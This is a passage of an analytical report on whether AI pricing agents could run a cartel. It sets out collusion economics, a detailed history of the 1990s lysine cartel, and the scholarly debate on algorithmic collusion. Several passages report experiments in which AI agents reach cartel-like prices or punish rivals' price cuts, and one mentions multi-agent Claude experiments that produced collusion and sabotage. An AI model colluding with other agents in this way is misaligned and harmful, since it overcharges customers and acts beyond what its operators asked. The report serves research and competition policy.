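# Which functions of a human cartel AI agents could perform without human help

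## What a cartel has to do, and what it means for AI agents to do it unaided

A cartel is a group of competitors who jointly restrain competition, usually by keeping prices high, and share the gain. Cartels have fixed the prices of vitamins, citric acid and industrial gases, and the commissions charged by fine-art auction houses. According to the case records, members did much more than choose a price. They bargained over how much each could sell, checked one another's sales, compensated those who sold less than their share, threatened those who cheated, made sure their own sales staff complied and hid the arrangement from the authorities.

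People did that work, but companies are now beginning to connect AI agents to their pricing and purchasing. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools for setting prices, sending email or making payments, for example. Whether such agents could run a cartel among themselves depends on which of the jobs above they can do without people, and they may be able to do only some of them.

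### Why sellers collude, and why they cheat

*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) gives about the smallest possible case, in which two firms each choose a low or a high price. Each earns 2 if both price low and 4 if both price high. If they choose different prices, the firm with the low price earns 6 and the other earns 1. Each firm earns more with the low price whatever its rival does (6 instead of 4 if the rival prices high, 2 instead of 1 if the rival prices low), so both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. The low price is the competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. The high price is the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit.

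Firms that met only once would have no way out of this, but real sellers meet again, so a price cut now can reduce their later profits. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) work out when the prospect of that loss is enough to stop cheating. Suppose two sellers make the same product at the same cost, and at the monopoly price each earns 50 per period, for a total of 100. A seller who undercuts the other by a penny takes the whole market and earns the full 100 for one period. After that, the rival prices at cost, and both earn zero for ever.

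What matters is how much a seller cares about later periods. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a seller gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Sticking to the high price is then worth

50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50/(1−δ),

while cheating is worth 100 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation pays if 50/(1−δ) is at least 100, which means that δ must be at least 1/2.

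With n sellers, each earns 100/n per period by cooperating, but a seller that cheats still takes 100. The same steps give a minimum discount factor of 1−1/n, which is two-thirds for three sellers and 0.9 for ten. A discount factor of 0.6 is therefore high enough for two sellers to hold the monopoly price but too low for three. Each additional seller makes collusion harder to sustain because every member has less to lose if it ends and more to gain by taking the others' sales.

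These thresholds are low. If δ reflects only the interest rate, two sellers can collude at rates up to 100% per period, and three at rates up to 50%. Where software resets prices daily, a period is one day, so almost any solvent firm is patient enough. Impatience is therefore unlikely to stop a cartel of AI agents in a market with few sellers. The obstacles lie in the conditions that this calculation assumes are already met.

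### The six functions

A cartel's first function is to agree on a price and on a sales quota for each member, meaning the volume or market share that the cartel assigns to it. In the example, the sellers start out with a price and an equal split. But once δ is above the threshold, they could sustain any price between cost and the monopoly price, and theory does not predict which one they will reach. Members also disagree about the split, and too small a share can lead a member to cheat. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a seller with a share s of the market cooperates only if δ is at least 1−s, so a seller with 30% needs a discount factor of 0.7, while one with half the market needs 0.5. The terms are rarely settled for good. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *Cartel bargaining and monitoring*, studied 41 international cartels that the European Commission had fined. In one of them, which fixed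 the price of the food preservatives called sorbates from 1978 to 1996, the German producer Hoechst expanded its plant in 1979 and asked at the next year's meeting for larger shares, including 53% of its home market, but the Japanese producers refused.

The second function is to check compliance. A deviation is a departure from the collusive terms for private gain, such as a secret discount. In the example, every deviation is visible after one period, but in most industrial markets only the customer who receives a discount can see it. A cheat who goes unnoticed for several periods collects the full 100 in each, which raises the threshold. Harrington's *How Do Cartels Operate?* (2006), a survey of about 20 European Commission decisions, found that cartels monitored prices but relied more on monitoring sales.

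A cartel also has to compensate members that sell less than their agreed share. Customers do not split exactly as the cartel planned, so some members sell too much and others too little even when all of them are honest. A member that falls short, like the 30% seller above, is tempted to cut its price although nobody has cheated it. Cartels dealt with this through payments or buy-backs, in which a member that sold above quota buys product from one that sold below it. In the cartel for monochloroacetic acid, an industrial chemical, senior executives met in 1996 to discuss market shares and whether any compensation was due, and left the details to their juniors.

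Economists have studied punishment more than any other cartel function. Punishment is a response by the other members that makes a deviation unprofitable, and Ivaldi and colleagues set two conditions for it. The cheat must lose more than it gains, and the others must find it in their interest to carry out the punishment after the cheating. The second condition is hard to meet because a price war also costs the punishers money. In the example it costs them all their profit, so after a deviation both sellers would do better to forgive and start again. If a seller expects to be forgiven, the threat of punishment won't deter it from cheating.

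A fifth function, holding the group together, is missing from the example because each seller there is a single decision-maker and no third seller enters. Real firms employ sales representatives, and Harrington's survey has a heading for over-zealous ones who undercut the cartel their bosses had joined. A cartel's membership also changes, and high prices attract outsiders to the market. Entry weakens punishment too, because a member who cheats has little to lose if new competitors are going to wipe out the profit anyway.

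Finally, a cartel has to stay hidden from customers, regulators and the members' own lawyers. This function conflicts with the others, since sales reports, meetings and balancing payments all leave evidence.

Levenstein and Suslow divide the work into broader tasks, namely agreeing on terms, enforcing them and preventing entry. The finer division is more useful for AI agents because enforcement involves both detecting price cuts and responding to them, and an agent might well detect every cut within seconds but never respond.

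### Explicit and tacit collusion

Collusion is explicit when firms reach it by communicating, as in a meeting, call or message, and tacit when they sustain it using only what each can see in the market. The economic mechanism is the same in both. Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from that price. He compares collusion to a contract that has to enforce itself because no court will.

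Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements between competitors to limit competition. Explicit collusion is therefore illegal, and in the United States it is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Tacit collusion is generally lawful, because courts look for evidence of communication between firms and have found no workable way to order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions.

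Cartels talk despite that difference. Their members met frequently even though every meeting risked discovery, so, as Harrington's survey infers, the meetings presumably earned them more than silence would have. Levenstein and Suslow suggest that the extra profit comes partly from talk, which helps firms settle on one of the many possible arrangements, and partly from good information about sales, which keeps them from starting price wars by mistake.

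This distinction determines how much AI agents have to do. Agents that collude tacitly don't need to negotiate terms or hide messages. They still need to notice and respond to price cuts, and it is hard to see how they could compensate one another without some exchange beyond ordinary pricing.

### Three kinds of AI agent

The experimental evidence comes from three quite different sorts of software, and a result for one does not carry over to another.

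A Q-learning agent is a simple program that learns by trial and error which price is most profitable in each situation. In Harrington's two-price market, the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. With four possible pairs and two prices to choose from, the agent needs only a table of eight numbers, each estimating what a price is worth in a situation. The agent usually picks the price with the highest number and occasionally tries the other one. After each period, it moves the number for the price it charged towards the profit it earned plus the discounted value of its best option in the next period. It cannot send or read messages, so experiments with Q-learning agents provide evidence only about tacit collusion. It also learns slowly, so it may be a poor guide to markets where costs and rivals change.

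A prompted language-model agent uses a large language model to read instructions and market data as text and reply with a price, often with notes to itself for later. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, point out that its objective is a sentence in a prompt, not a formula, and that it can form hypotheses in words about how a rival will react. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that such a model doesn't need costly training in each market, which removes one of the barriers that made collusion by Q-learning agents seem unlikely. The training text of these models also includes textbook treatments of oligopoly, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) observes. How a firm sets up the agent matters a great deal. Bichler and colleagues found that agents which chose a price every period from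 the raw history of rivals' prices could keep prices high against copies of themselves, while agents that worked from summaries and updated their pricing only at intervals drifted towards the competitive price.

The third kind is a language model that researchers have trained further by reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. In Tran and Yu (2026), *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, the score for each price was the profit from that period plus discounted profit from later ones. Some models trained against copies of themselves and others against rivals that followed a fixed script. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and trained on about 100,000 periods of play, compared with millions for the Q-learning agents in the same work. Their failures are therefore weak evidence of what a leading company's model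 could learn.

A programmer sets the discount factor in the pricing example as a number if the agent uses Q-learning or is a model being trained with reinforcement learning. Nobody sets it for a prompted agent. The prompt might ask for the highest total profit, and the agent's patience then depends on how the model interprets that instruction.

### What counts as unaided

"Unaided" means that no human tells the agents to collude or carries messages, money or threats for them, and that the agents use only the tools they have for their jobs. People may still deploy the agents, connect them to a shop's price list and tell each one to earn as much as it can for its own firm.

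In a recent US case, competing hotels in Atlantic City used a common pricing platform. According to the complaint, they gave it current non-public prices and occupancy figures, understood that their competitors did the same, and followed its recommendations very often. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court let the claim go ahead in July 2026. If the allegations are true, this was an aided cartel, however sophisticated the software, because people arranged the exchange of information and the software did the calculations.

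The definition concerns who does the work, not who is legally responsible. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, sees a gap in Article 101 where self-learning algorithms coordinate prices without human input or any explicit agreement. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, seemed less concerned in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. In his view, intent "travels with the human decision" to contribute to a system and rely on it. But his examples involve people who know what their system is doing, so they do not settle the case of a manager whose agent, asked to make a profit, formed a cartel without the manager's knowledge.

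Near-future means the next two years, to about the end of 2028, and assumes that agents gain longer memory, more tools and direct access to payments. These assumptions are modest. Bichler and colleagues describe commercial designs in which a merchant's agent already connects to catalogue, inventory and pricing systems and prepares price changes for an operator to approve. France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, expects agents to automate some or all of the purchasing process, although such services had not reached the French market when it published *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*. The AI developer Anthropic says in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that a rise in real-world dealings between agents is imminent, and its own experiments with groups of Claude agents produced collusion, sabotage and failures to coordinate. Access to payments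 is probably the largest change for a cartel, because without it an agent can promise compensation but cannot pay it.

### Measuring collusion and grading the evidence

Experiments need a yardstick that works across markets with different costs and customers. The profit index does this by placing profit on a scale where 0 is profit at the competitive price and 1 is profit at the monopoly price:

profit index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

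In Harrington's market, where the two benchmarks are 2 and 4, an average profit of 3.5 per firm gives an index of 0.75. The index can fall below zero, even when prices are high. Tran and Yu tested one small model before any training, and it priced so far above the monopoly level that it drove its customers away and had a profit index of −1.69.

A high profit index also does not show that the agents are enforcing high prices. Tran and Yu trained one set of agents against a rival that copied their last price and another against a rival that habitually undercut them, then paired agents from each set with their own copies. In the first run of each design, the pair reached a profit index of 0.96. To test what kept prices high, the experimenters copied the running market and forced one agent to cut its price by 10% for a single period. The agents from the first set did not react, so the cut was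 profitable. Those from the second set matched it in full, and the cut lost money. An outside observer who looked only at prices and profits could not have told the two pairs apart. Only four of the nine runs in the second design produced agents that enforced high prices by matching the cut.

The evidence for each cartel function therefore needs a grade that depends on how the behaviour came about. There are three.

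- Shown unprompted: agents did it when their instructions or training asked only for profit. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, matched a rival's 10% price cut in full without instructions to punish, where a seller thinking only of current profit would have followed about a third of the way. It still reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions.
- Shown only when instructed or specially trained: agents did it because somebody told them to, or because an experimenter designed the training to draw it out. Tran and Yu's small models learned to wage a costly price war against a cheat only after the experimenters had forced such wars, or random prices, into their training. Training against a rival scripted to cheat belongs here as well.
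- Not shown: no experiment has produced the behaviour. Sometimes agents had the chance and did not take it, as with the uninstructed language-model traders in the same work, none of which punished a rival. Sometimes nobody has run the test, and then the grade is no evidence that agents would fail it.

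## The lysine cartel and what case records can show

All six functions appear in the record of a cartel that five lysine producers ran in the early 1990s. Lysine is an amino acid that farmers feed to pigs and chickens to make them grow. Every producer's lysine is the same, so customers choose almost entirely on price. Few cartels have left better evidence, because one of the negotiators spent more than two and a half years recording the others for the FBI.

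### From price war to price agreement

Until 1991 three Asian companies made all the world's commercial lysine: Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko of Japan, and Sewon of South Korea. They sometimes fixed prices. Then Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American crop-processing company, opened a plant that roughly doubled world capacity, and a second Korean company, Cheil, entered on a smaller scale. ADM cut its prices to win customers, and Harrington reports that the average US price fell from $1.32 a pound to $0.68.

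ADM did not want the price war to last. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 June 2000* (2001), which fined the five companies, ADM let its rivals know early on that it meant to be a big producer but would rather become one through coordination. It also invited them to inspect its plant. Levenstein and Suslow interpret such tours as a costly signal, in which a company reveals private information about its capacity and costs to show that it could do well without a deal and so deserves a large quota. The tour carried a real risk for ADM, since a visitor from Ajinomoto tried to get a sample of the microbe that ADM used.

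Executives from ADM, Ajinomoto and Kyowa met in Mexico City in June 1992, partly because it was outside the reach of US antitrust law. Kanne (2000), in *United States of America v. Michael D. Andreas and Terrance S. Wilson*, the appeal court's opinion in the case against two ADM executives, writes that the companies easily agreed to raise the US price to $1.05 by October and $1.20 by December. Sales volumes were harder to agree on. ADM wanted a third of world sales for itself and a third for Ajinomoto, leaving a third for the other three companies. Ajinomoto thought ADM deserved less and doubted that it could make that much lysine. The companies left without quotas but still raised their prices.

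Both Harrington's figures and the trial evidence show that the companies raised the price by more than 40% and lost the gain within months. In Harrington's figures, the price began rising in November 1992, reached $0.98, and fell back to $0.68 by March 1993. In the trial evidence, it began rising in the summer of 1992 and peaked at $1.05. Perhaps one set of figures reflects what customers paid and the other what producers announced.

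### Why the first attempt failed

The members blamed the lack of quotas. At trial their executives testified that it had left every company tempted to undercut the rest. The talks of 1992 had in fact got some way towards quotas. The other producers had accepted a total of 48,000 tonnes for ADM, but they could not agree on the rest. Cheil, for example, wanted 15,000 tonnes when Ajinomoto and Kyowa were offering 6,000. (Harrington's survey lists a full set of quotas for 1992, but the European Commission's chronology shows that these were the Japanese companies' proposal, which the Koreans did not accept.)

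Events in Europe give the members' explanation some support. In November 1992 Sewon promised Ajinomoto that it would sell no more than 6,000 tonnes a year there. The following February, the four Asian producers noted that the European price had held while the world price was falling, and they attributed this to restraint by Sewon and Ajinomoto. That is the members' own interpretation, and the European price didn't hold for long, because ADM cut its prices there that spring.

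A breakdown in communication is one of at least three other explanations. When the Asian producers met on 30 November 1992, they noted that ADM was offering very low prices. They had lost contact with ADM after the FBI appeared at its offices, so they decided that they could only wait. The silence was short, since ADM was proposing quotas to Kyowa again by 21 January, but it came when members suspected ADM of cheating and could not ask it for an explanation.

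Supply also began to outpace demand in late 1992 or early 1993, according to the account of the trial evidence in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellee and Cross-Appellant United States of America*. Every seller loses orders in a glut, and none can easily tell whether a rival undercut it or the customer bought less.

The third possibility is that ADM cut its prices to get a better deal. Levenstein and Suslow call this a bargaining price war, in which a company sells cheaply to show the others that it can do without an agreement on their terms. The timing fits, since Ajinomoto predicted in November 1992 that ADM would soon ask for more, and by May 1993 ADM was asking for 65,000 tonnes. If this is right, the lack of quotas still explains the collapse, but because the members were fighting over what the quotas should be, not because quotas would have prevented cheating.

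In June 1993 the five companies met in Vancouver and agreed on prices, but again failed to agree on volumes. Prices still rose all summer. Floods on the Mississippi had destroyed much of the US soybean crop, and soybean meal is the main natural substitute for lysine. An agreement on price alone could therefore work for a while in a favourable market. The quotas that followed began in the same conditions, so the record cannot show their effect separately from the market's.

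The lysine case does support the narrower conclusion that the producers found it easier to agree on a price than to keep to it. The five companies were experienced and could meet and telephone as they liked, but they could not hold the agreed price once the market weakened. An experiment in which AI agents talk and settle on a high price therefore reproduces the easier part of the cartel's work.

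### How the quota cartel worked

The deadlock ended in October 1993 at a meeting in Irvine, California, between Michael Andreas, ADM's vice chairman, and Kazutoshi Yamada of Ajinomoto. Andreas threatened to flood the market if they failed to agree. They used each company's 1993 sales as its base and divided up the growth they expected in 1994. Each of the three smaller producers would get 2,000 extra tonnes, and ADM and Ajinomoto would get the rest. ADM settled for much less than a third of the market in return for a large part of that growth. In December, all the companies except Cheil accepted the plan at a meeting in Tokyo.

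| Producer | Proposal of July 1992 (tonnes) | Quota for 1994 (tonnes) | Share of 1994 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajinomoto | 73,500 | 84,000 | 34% |
| ADM | 48,000 | 67,000 | 27% |
| Kyowa | 37,000 | 46,000 | 19% |
| Sewon | 20,500 | 34,000 | 14% |
| Cheil | 6,000 | 14,000 (later 17,000) | 6% |

To check compliance, each company reported its sales every month to Kanji Mimoto, a manager at Ajinomoto, who sent back a table comparing each company's sales with its quota. His table for January to May 1994 showed ADM with 25.2% of world sales against a quota of 27%. The vitamin producers had a similar but more elaborate system. Mimoto had to rely on the figures the companies gave him. The companies agreed that they needed an audit but never agreed on who should do it. Sewon wanted one accounting firm to audit every company, while ADM and the Japanese companies insisted on using their own accountants.

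ADM also introduced a buy-back rule from the citric acid cartel, to which it belonged, with the balancing purchases due at the end of the year. Mimoto testified that because the other manufacturers now guaranteed his company's sales, "lowering the price is very silly". According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the members never used the rule for 1994 because they all finished close enough to their quotas. The case is therefore evidence that a promise of compensation can get members to comply with a cartel agreement, but it does not show members paying compensation.

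In 1994, collusion held better for market shares than for prices. Shares at the end of the year almost matched the quotas. The European Commission puts the European price at about 5 Deutschmarks a kilogram until early 1995, but according to its own chronology, members noted prices below 4.70 in June 1994, when the agreed price was 5.10, and prices of 4.40 to 4.50 by December. Even so, Europeans were paying about as much as in early 1991, although world capacity had doubled and demand had grown by only about 60%.

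Cheil joined the quota scheme in March 1994, when it accepted a quota of 17,000 tonnes. It later told the Commission that it had already decided to expand its capacity to 40,000 tonnes and knew it would not comply. Cheil had a reason to say so, since it was arguing that it had never really been party to the quotas. But if its account is true, the other members had accepted a false promise from a company whose sales figures they could not audit.

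Sewon was more open about what it wanted, and it received most of the threats. In November 1992 Ajinomoto's European subsidiary told Sewon to cut its sales in Europe or face an anti-dumping complaint, which would have made trade law a way to enforce the cartel. Two days later ADM and Ajinomoto discussed having ADM sell lysine in Korea "so that Sewon will behave elsewhere". The main confrontation came in August 1994, when Sewon, which was building a plant for the Chinese market, demanded 50,000 tonnes for 1995. At a meeting in Zurich that October, ADM said that it would raise its Korean sales from 1,000 to 5,000 tonnes a year and could force the world price down to $1.30 a kilogram, or about $0.59 a pound. Kyowa suggested buying Sewon and asked who its second-largest shareholder was.

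Sewon did not give in to the threats. In December Ajinomoto offered to let it sell 40,000 tonnes itself and to buy another 6,000 tonnes from it for resale under Ajinomoto's brand. Sewon refused that too. The other producers went ahead with quotas for 1995 without Sewon, which promised only to respect the agreed price. By April Sewon had sold more than the others thought it should. They protested, and at the same meeting they lowered the agreed European price. The Commission's chronology contains no sign that ADM carried out its threats before the cartel ended two months later. One likely reason is that a price war would have hurt everybody, as Ajinomoto had pointed out to Sewon.

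The members also worried about their own sales staff. Andreas told Yamada that ADM's agents had no discretion over price, while the Asian companies' agents made their own deals with customers. He urged Ajinomoto to centralise. ADM at first hid the cartel from its sales staff, but by mid-1994 it was holding its European sales organisation to the price of 5.10 Deutschmarks it had agreed with its rivals.

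For cover, the companies set up an amino acid working party inside a genuine trade association in Brussels, which gave them a reason to be in the same city. They wrote false agendas for their own meetings, and Mimoto left messages at ADM under the name Tani. In January 1995 they met in Atlanta during a large poultry industry convention, when many of their customers were in town. *The Fly On The Wall Has Been Bugged* (Hammond, 2001), a speech by the head of criminal enforcement at the US Justice Department's antitrust division, describes the executives arriving at staggered times so that nobody would see them enter as a group. As they waited, with the FBI filming them, they joked that one empty chair was for Tyson Foods, the largest US buyer of lysine, and another for the FBI. An agent dressed as a hotel employee then knocked on the door to return a briefcase containing a hidden recorder,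 which the FBI's informant had left in the restaurant.

The informant was Mark Whitacre, who ran the ADM division that made lysine. The cartel ended when the FBI searched the offices of ADM and of two rivals' US subsidiaries on 27 June 1995. ADM paid a $70 million fine in the United States for its role, and Andreas and Terrance Wilson, another ADM executive, each received a two-year prison sentence.

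### What the records leave out

Cartel records come only from cartels that were caught. Harrington's survey covers about two-thirds of the relevant European Commission decisions from 2000 to 2004, and he warns that the cartels in it may have been caught because they were less effective. Authorities may also prefer to prosecute easy cases.

The FBI discovered the lysine cartel because of a lie Whitacre told his bosses at ADM, not because of poor performance. He was embezzling millions from the company and, to cover it up, claimed that an Ajinomoto engineer was offering to name a saboteur in ADM's plant for $10 million. The chief executive believed him and called the CIA, which passed the matter to the FBI. When an FBI agent proposed tapping Whitacre's telephone to catch the extortionist, Whitacre admitted that he had made the story up and offered to inform on the cartel.

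The gaps in the record matter for AI agents because the missing cases probably involved less organisation. A cartel that needs few meetings and little paperwork leaves less for investigators to find, and lawful tacit collusion produces no case file. The surviving cases may therefore exaggerate how much organisation it takes to keep prices high. They are good evidence of how cartels bargained, reported sales and promised compensation, but much weaker evidence that colluding sellers have to do these things.

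Another problem is that the evidence comes from interested parties. Harrington notes that his material comes from the prosecuting side, and that some of it originated with cartel members seeking leniency. Ajinomoto offered its full cooperation in July 1996, immediately after the Commission announced that it would reduce fines for companies that helped. Kyowa and Sewon later handed over business records and minutes, and Cheil interviewed its staff. ADM did not answer the Commission's questions about itself. Much of the evidence that ADM bullied the others therefore comes from companies with a reason to present themselves as its victims.

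The FBI tapes partly correct for this. For example, they include Andreas making his threat in Irvine. But Whitacre, the informant, also took part in the conversations he recorded. According to Kanne's opinion, he was ADM's only representative at the Sapporo meeting in August 1994. The European Commission says that ADM threatened a new price war at that meeting and predicted severe damage to Sewon. If both accounts are right, Whitacre made that threat while working for the FBI. He also had much discretion over which conversations to record, lied to his handlers and kept stealing from ADM during the investigation.

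Wilson's lawyer argued at trial that his client had met competitors to get information from an Asian cartel that had controlled the market for years (The Agribusiness Examiner, 1998), but the jury convicted Wilson.

How much the cartel raised prices remains in dispute, and the experts had ties to the two sides. The economist John Connor, whose work supplies Harrington's US prices, testified in a civil suit against ADM. He estimated that the cartel overcharged US buyers by $155 million to $166 million, according to the Illinois Legal Times. White, who had links to ADM's side of the damages litigation, questioned in *Lysine and Price Fixing* how long and how severe the price-fixing had been. Ajinomoto argued that soybean and cereal prices caused virtually all movements in lysine prices. The cartel's effect on prices is the least certain part of the case. The recordings, minutes and sales tables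 from the time are much firmer evidence of what members proposed, reported and threatened.

### How long cartels last

The sorbates cartel lasted about 18 years, and the producers of vitamin B5 divided up their market from 1991 to 1999. Levenstein and Suslow found in earlier work that, other things being equal, international cartels are more likely to endure if they have a sophisticated internal organisation, which includes regular exchange of information. This finding fits the contrast between the lysine producers' two attempts, although it too comes from cartels that authorities had uncovered.

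The lysine case also shows how much a cartel's measured duration depends on what one counts. The Commission found a single infringement lasting five years, starting in mid-1990, the earliest date from which it could prove that the three Asian producers were fixing prices together. ADM took part for three of those years. Ajinomoto argued that the cartel had worked systematically for no more than a year and a half, from January 1994, and that earlier agreements had soon broken down. The 1992 price agreement, counted on its own, lasted less than a year.

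The end date can also mislead, because it is often just the date the authorities stepped in. The average duration of these cartels therefore partly reflects how quickly investigators work, and it leaves out cartels that were never discovered or that collapsed before anyone noticed. When the FBI searched ADM's offices, the lysine producers were still quarrelling over Sewon's sales, but they had already arranged to meet in the Cayman Islands ten days later.

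## Three views of what AI agents could do alone

The lysine producers needed meetings, monthly sales tables and repeated threats to keep their prices up. Researchers disagree about how much of that work AI agents would have to do. The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke think pricing software can keep prices high just by tracking rivals' prices and reacting to them. Sceptics, mostly economists and computer scientists, reply that organising is the hard part of running a cartel and that software is bad at it. Others expect agents built on language models to do the organising themselves, and some of them think very capable agents would need to do very little of it.

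### High prices without organisation

Ezrachi and Stucke, in *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, distinguish four ways in which software could lead to high prices. People can use it to carry out a cartel they have already agreed to. Competitors can leave their pricing to the same outside company, as the Atlantic City hotels allegedly did. A firm can program its own software to follow rivals' price increases and punish their cuts, without contacting anyone. Or software that learns for itself can discover that high prices are most profitable, without anyone intending it to. Only this last kind would count as acting without human help, since in the other cases a person has arranged the collusion or built it in.

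Ezrachi and Stucke (2017), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, a note for the OECD, expect silent collusion only in certain markets. A few sellers must offer much the same product at visible prices, and a seller that cuts its price must face a credible response. Entry must also be difficult, and no customer can be large enough to tempt a seller into a private deal. The lysine market would probably have failed this test, because buyers like Tyson Foods were large and sellers could not see the discounts their rivals gave to buyers.

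Ezrachi and Stucke's main argument is that a discount pays only if customers arrive before rivals match it, and software can match it almost at once. They draw on evidence from petrol stations. In Germany, where five companies dominated the market, station operators used to drive past their competitors several times a day to note their prices, and rivals generally followed an increase within three to six hours. The government then made stations report every price change in real time, hoping that drivers would find the cheapest station. Ralf Dewenter and colleagues found that petrol prices instead rose by 1.2 to 3.3 euro cents compared with a control group. Chile made its stations post their prices online in 2012, and Fernando Luco found that their margins grew by 10% on average, with the smallest increases in areas where drivers shopped around most.

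These studies measured the effect of publishing prices, not of using AI, and they don't show that faster punishment was the cause. Five equal sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.8 to sustain collusion. If rivals respond within a day, that is an interest rate of 25% a day, so the German companies were already reacting far faster than the theory requires. Better information is a more likely explanation, since each company could now see every rival's price, not just those on an operator's route.

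Speed may matter more when sellers are trying to reach a high price. The first seller to raise its price loses customers until the others follow, so going first is expensive if they take a week to do so. Software can raise a price, wait a few seconds for rivals to follow and withdraw the increase if they don't. This is one reason Ezrachi and Stucke think silent collusion could spread from markets with two sellers to markets with five or six.

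Some experimental evidence supports them when there are only two sellers. Nan Zhou and colleagues wrote an algorithm to draw a human rival into collusion, and let the two choose how much to produce without communicating. The algorithm and the human reached almost full collusion after about 400 rounds, while pairs of humans took about 800. But because the researchers designed the algorithm to collude, the experiment does not show that an agent would find such a strategy unprompted.

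The economists Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues are more cautious than the lawyers. They ran the best-known pricing experiments, in which Q-learning agents raised prices without communicating. In *Algorithmic Collusion* (2020), they write that relatively little is known, so reasonable people can disagree about whether algorithms can collude at all and whether such collusion would raise new problems for competition policy.

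### Organisation as the hard part

The economists Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis doubt that sellers who don't communicate would find a common price. In a presentation that Ezrachi and Stucke quote, they argue that "coordination problems are hard to solve without communication".

Sellers are less likely to arrive at the same price independently when there are more of them. Suppose that sellers could sustain any of five high prices, and that each picks one at random without consulting the others. Two sellers will pick the same price one time in five, three sellers one time in 25, and six sellers about one time in 3,000. When they fail to match, the seller with the lowest price takes the customers, so the sellers learn that lower prices are more profitable. Real sellers don't have to guess, because one can lead and the others can follow. The disagreement is largely about how well that works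 with more than two sellers.

Laboratory experiments with people mostly support Kühn and Tadelis. Potters and Suetens, whom Ezrachi and Stucke quote, wrote in 2013 that tacit collusion was frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. Horstmann and colleagues later found no robust evidence of this steady decline in the earlier experiments, but they did find it in two of their own. Even a brief conversation helped larger groups collude, and Fonseca and Normann found that groups that had colluded while talking could keep prices high afterwards. Cooper and Kühn found that talking showed people how others understood the market and whether they meant to punish cheating. Conversation may therefore help with punishment as well as with choosing a price.

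Schwalbe (2018), in *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion*, used this research to argue that legal scholars had made algorithmic collusion look far too easy. He considered exchanging information vital to collusion among more than two firms, and concluded that algorithmic collusion was not then an important concern for competition policy. He added that the agents in the pricing experiments learned slowly and did not reach the full monopoly profit. The point about profit is weak, because a cartel that captures only part of the monopoly profit still harms its customers. The point about communication is stronger but partly outdated, because in 2018 algorithms could learn to communicate only in limited ways, which is no longer true of agents built on language models.

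In *Algorithmic collusion*, Dorner (2021) criticises the experiments from a computer scientist's perspective, arguing that the literature overestimates how far recent progress in machine learning applies to the complex coordination problem firms face in forming a cartel. Experimenters use simulated markets simple enough for simple algorithms to handle, and so avoid many of the problems that arise in practical machine learning.

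Sceptics also deny that a high price proves there is a cartel. Sellers' software once priced a book about flies at $24 million on Amazon. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Pricing*, suggest that each seller's program set its price as a multiple of the other's. If one seller charges 0.99 times its rival's price and the rival charges 1.3 times the first seller's, every round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.3, or 1.287. A $50 book passes $24 million after 52 rounds, and neither seller profits, because nobody buys it. High profits can also be misleading evidence of a cartel. In Tran and Yu's experiment, two pairs of agents earned equally high profits, but one pair did not react when a seller cut its price.

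Both sides agree that software is fast, and ProMarket's *Pricing Algorithms Aren't Colluding, Yet* accepts that it can adapt prices almost instantaneously. But in some markets speed could make collusion harder. Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved in 2007 that collusion is impossible when firms can adjust output quickly but have only noisy information about their rivals' actions. When firms make decisions more frequently, each new observation reveals less about whether somebody cheated, so firms that punish on that evidence will often punish by mistake. Calvano and colleagues note that the proof assumes firms interpret the noisy information optimally, and leave open whether the result holds for pricing algorithms.

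Ezrachi and Stucke reply that people who spend a few hours in a laboratory are a poor substitute for companies that have watched one another for years. They also cite the courts, which have long accepted that sellers can reach high prices without communicating. Richard Posner, an antitrust scholar who became a judge, thought in 1969 that sellers were unlikely to manage this without some explicit communication. In 2015 he wrote an appeals court opinion rejecting a claim that US mobile phone companies had fixed the price of text messages. A T-Mobile executive had called the latest increase "colusive" in an email, but Posner did not think the email suggested an express agreement.

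Citing the courts does little to answer an economic objection, because judges decide what a plaintiff must prove and have not measured how often sellers collude without communicating. Ezrachi and Stucke themselves mention that firms may communicate and hide it successfully.

Their better argument is that if software could not collude silently, firms that already enjoyed high prices would lose money by adopting it, yet firms do adopt it, and some vendors advertise it as a way to avoid price wars. A Danish chain with about 700 petrol stations bought such a system, and in a test, stations using it earned margins 5% higher than those without it. This result is ambiguous, because better estimates of what customers will pay would also raise margins.

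The legal debate is still unsettled. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that tacit collusion by algorithms is a form of "tacit agreement", and that courts could tell firms to avoid anticompetitive algorithms without controlling prices.

### Agents that organise themselves

Most of this debate concerned software that could not hold a conversation. Agents built on language models can, which turns the sceptics' main objection into a reason for concern. If communication is what allows several sellers to collude, agents that communicate well should be able to collude too. In a 2025 report on the risks of interacting AI agents, the AI researcher Lewis Hammond and his colleagues treat collusion as one of three main ways groups of agents can go wrong.

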